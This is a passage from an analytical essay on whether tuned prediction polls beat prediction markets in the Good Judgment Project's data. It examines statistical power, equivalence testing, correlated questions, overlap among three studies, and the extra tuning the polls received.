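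The two figures together imply that the Project's formula beat the Project's own market by about 27 percent. According to the 2022 review, that market used the LMSR, so this looks like a much bigger win for polls than the 6 to 10 percent of the fourth season, but the comparison has two problems. The more serious one is that the crowds differed. The formula drew on elite forecasters as well as ordinary ones, and in the third season, when the study took place, all the elite forecasters were in the polls. The researchers also picked the formula after seeing how about twenty methods had scored, though they replied that several of the others were within 2 percent of it, which suggests that picking the best one did not inflate the lead much.

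In 2022, Leech and Yagudin concluded with 85 percent confidence that prediction polls beat prediction markets "in the current market regime", by which they meant low subsidies, low volume and a narrow range of traders. They noted that few studies had tested this. Their conclusion is reasonable for such markets, but volume, at least, is no longer low on Polymarket and Kalshi.

A reader commented on the review that market platforms differ too much in what they can do to be compared this way. Yagudin replied that he saw few innovations that made a difference. The Project's third season gives the commenter some support, because two kinds of market with similar crowds and the same questions differed by 14 percent. But if platforms differ too much to compare, nobody can say that markets are better than polls either.

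### A gap of 0.015 and what it could hide

In the fourth season, tuned polls scored 0.015 better than markets, with a standard error of 0.010. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from polls being 0.035 better to markets being 0.005 better. Relative to the markets' average score of 0.194, polls could be anywhere from 18 percent better to about 2 percent worse. In the study by Dana and colleagues, combined beliefs scored 0.017 better than the market price, with a 95 percent confidence interval from beliefs being 0.040 better to prices being 0.006 better.

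The ranges are wide because the two methods often differ a lot on a single question, in either direction. In the study by Dana and colleagues, the standard deviation of the difference was about 0.125 per question, seven times the average lead. Averaging over more questions reduces this noise, but halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

The number of questions needed follows from the same figures. A study's power is its chance of finding a significant result when a difference of a given size really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. To reach that with the standard 5 percent threshold, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to cross the threshold, plus 0.84 so that the result lands above it 80 percent of the time. The two observed gaps were only 1.51 and 1.44 standard errors. If they are the true gaps, then

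questions needed = questions used × (2.8 ÷ observed gap in standard errors)²

which gives 136 × (2.8 ÷ 1.51)², or about 470, for the fourth season and 113 × (2.8 ÷ 1.44)², or about 430, for Dana and colleagues. The whole tournament resolved 482 questions in four seasons. The Project would have needed nearly all of them for one comparison, without changing either system along the way.

If polls really were better by 0.015 to 0.017, the two studies had only about 30 to 33 percent power to detect it. Studies with this many questions would miss a difference of that size about two times in three.

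The true gap might also be smaller than the observed one. Confirming a gap half as large would take four times as many questions, or nearly 1,900. After the researchers extremized the elite market's prices, the elite polls led by only 0.005. At the same level of noise, confirming a lead that small would take more than 4,000 questions, or about 35 seasons of the tournament.

### "Not significant" is not "equal"

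Atanasov and colleagues accurately describe the two systems as "statistically tied", but this does not show that they are equally good. The estimated poll lead of 0.015 lies halfway between 0 and 0.030, so the data fit a true poll lead of 0.030 as well as no lead at all.

Showing that two systems are practically equal requires a different test. The researcher first decides how large a gap would matter, then checks whether the data rule out a gap that large. If an organisation would ignore any gap below 0.010, the usual test requires the whole 90 percent confidence interval to lie within 0.010 of zero. The fourth season's interval runs from polls being 0.031 better to markets being 0.001 better, so it fails. Even if the two systems were exactly equal, a study would need about 1,150 questions to have an 80 percent chance of passing.

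The fourth season does, however, give good evidence against a large lead for this type of market with these crowds, because the interval barely extends to the markets' side. It gives much weaker evidence against a large lead for polls. The main reservation is that most experienced elite forecasters chose to stay in the polls, which may have helped the polls.

### Questions that share a cause

All these calculations assume that each question provides separate evidence. When one event settles several questions, a method that judges the event well scores well on all of them. Crane and Strumpf studied the accuracy of 59 markets on the 2024 American elections: one for the national winner, 51 for the state winners and seven for Senate races. A single national shift in opinion could have moved most of them the same way.

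A standard formula shows how much this matters:

effective number of questions = number of questions ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where m is the number of questions in each related group and r is the correlation, within a group, between one method's lead on one question and its lead on another. If the fourth season's questions came in groups of five with a correlation of 0.25, the divisor would be 2, and the 136 questions would be worth 68. The standard error would rise from 0.010 to 0.014, and the interval would run from polls being 0.043 better to markets being 0.013 better. The number needed for 80 percent power would double to more than 900.

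Nobody has published the correlation for these questions, so the figure of 0.25 is only an illustration.

The study that Tabarrok quotes covers a million forecasts, but even a sample that large can't rank the platforms when their questions aren't matched.

### Three papers, one tournament

The study by Dana and colleagues, the one by Atanasov and colleagues, and *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* all found that polls did as well as markets or better. These results are not independent, because all three studies used data from the Good Judgment Project, had Atanasov, Mellers and Tetlock as co-authors, and drew on volunteers recruited through the same channels.

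The papers also share data. Together they compare the two systems on 397 separate questions. Their individual counts of 261, 113 and 136 add up to 510, but the 113 came from the third season, which the 261 already include. The third season's double auction appears in all three papers. It is the market in part of the randomized trial, the source of the prices that Dana and colleagues tested, and the losing design in the comparison of market designs. If its traders had an unlucky year, that would affect the results of all three papers.

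If polls' leads of 0.015 and 0.017 were two independent estimates of the same thing, pooling them would give a lead of about 0.016 with a standard error of 0.008. The p-value would be about 0.04, low enough to name polls the winner by the usual 0.05 standard.

But the two leads come from different comparisons. One is the lead of team polls over a market maker, and the other is the lead of a formula over a double auction. The formula also used answers from people who could see the market price before answering. A pooled figure would therefore not describe any system that someone could set up.

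The football studies have a similar problem because they all used one contest. In the table, only the Project's research tested a tuned aggregate of ordinary forecasters against a market. Good Judgment's comparisons with Polymarket used new questions and a real-money market, but the company grew out of the Project and scored its own forecasts. The evidence for tuned polls therefore comes largely from one tournament that ended in 2015.

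Atanasov and colleagues warn against concluding from the tie that the choice of system doesn't matter in general. Their questions covered geopolitics, economics and public health, and were written to resolve in the near future. The researchers suggest testing long-term trends and rare events as well.

### The polls got more of the work

The Project put more effort into improving its polls than its markets. In a 2019 passage that Yagudin quotes below the Arb review, Mellers and Tetlock wrote that they had gradually got better at improving prediction polls, but that "it proved stubbornly hard to improve prediction markets." *Forecasting Tournaments* credits the Project's victory partly to elite teams and to fine-tuned formulas for combining forecasts. The elite teams worked only in polls until the fourth season.

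By the fourth season, the researchers had 346 resolved questions (85 + 114 + 147) for re-estimating the poll formula, which by then also weighted forecasters by their test scores and time spent on the platform. But the market maker's liquidity setting never changed.

The markets could be improved more than Mellers and Tetlock suggest. Replacing the double auction with a market maker improved the score by 14 percent, and extremizing the elite market's prices improved it by 7 percent. For comparison, the full formula improved the ordinary polls by 11 percent over a simple average in the fourth season. Mellers and Tetlock wrote before the paper with the market results came out, and they may have been referring to attempts to make the traders themselves more accurate.

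The accuracy measure may also have favoured the polls. The researchers compared the two systems by their average daily Brier score. The poll forecasters' leaderboard used the same score, and the researchers tuned the formula to reduce it, whereas traders competed for play money.

This matters because, as the Arb review points out, averaging scores over days can reward dishonest forecasts when a question can close early. Suppose an event has a 50 percent chance of happening tomorrow, which would close the question after one day. Otherwise the question stays open for 100 days and resolves no. Today's forecast makes up the whole score in the first case and only a hundredth of it in the second, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering 99 percent today. Real questions are far less lopsided, and it is unclear whether forecasters noticed the incentive. But the flaw affects any question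 about whether something will happen by a deadline, and the Project asked many of those.

The opposing reading is that markets have an advantage because they need less of this work. In the fourth season, an off-the-shelf market with no tuning lost by 0.015 to polls whose formula had been tuned on 346 earlier questions, but it beat ordinary polls without that formula by 0.013. An organisation that asks 30 questions a year would need more than 11 years to collect 346 of its own. It could borrow the Project's settings instead, but they might not suit its own forecasters.

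In the replication projects, the closest example of forecasting without a track record, the market was slightly more accurate than the simple average.

Both readings fit the data. If a little tuning would improve markets as much as it improved polls, the Project's tests understate how good markets can be. If markets already do most of what the formula does, further tuning would gain little, and the tie is about what one should expect. Extremizing alone closed about 70 percent of the gap for the elite prices, which favours the first reading. Dana and colleagues found that extremizing did not improve the double auction's prices, which favours the second. The Project re-estimated the polls' settings each season but did not do the same for a market, so the evidence can't settle which reading is right.
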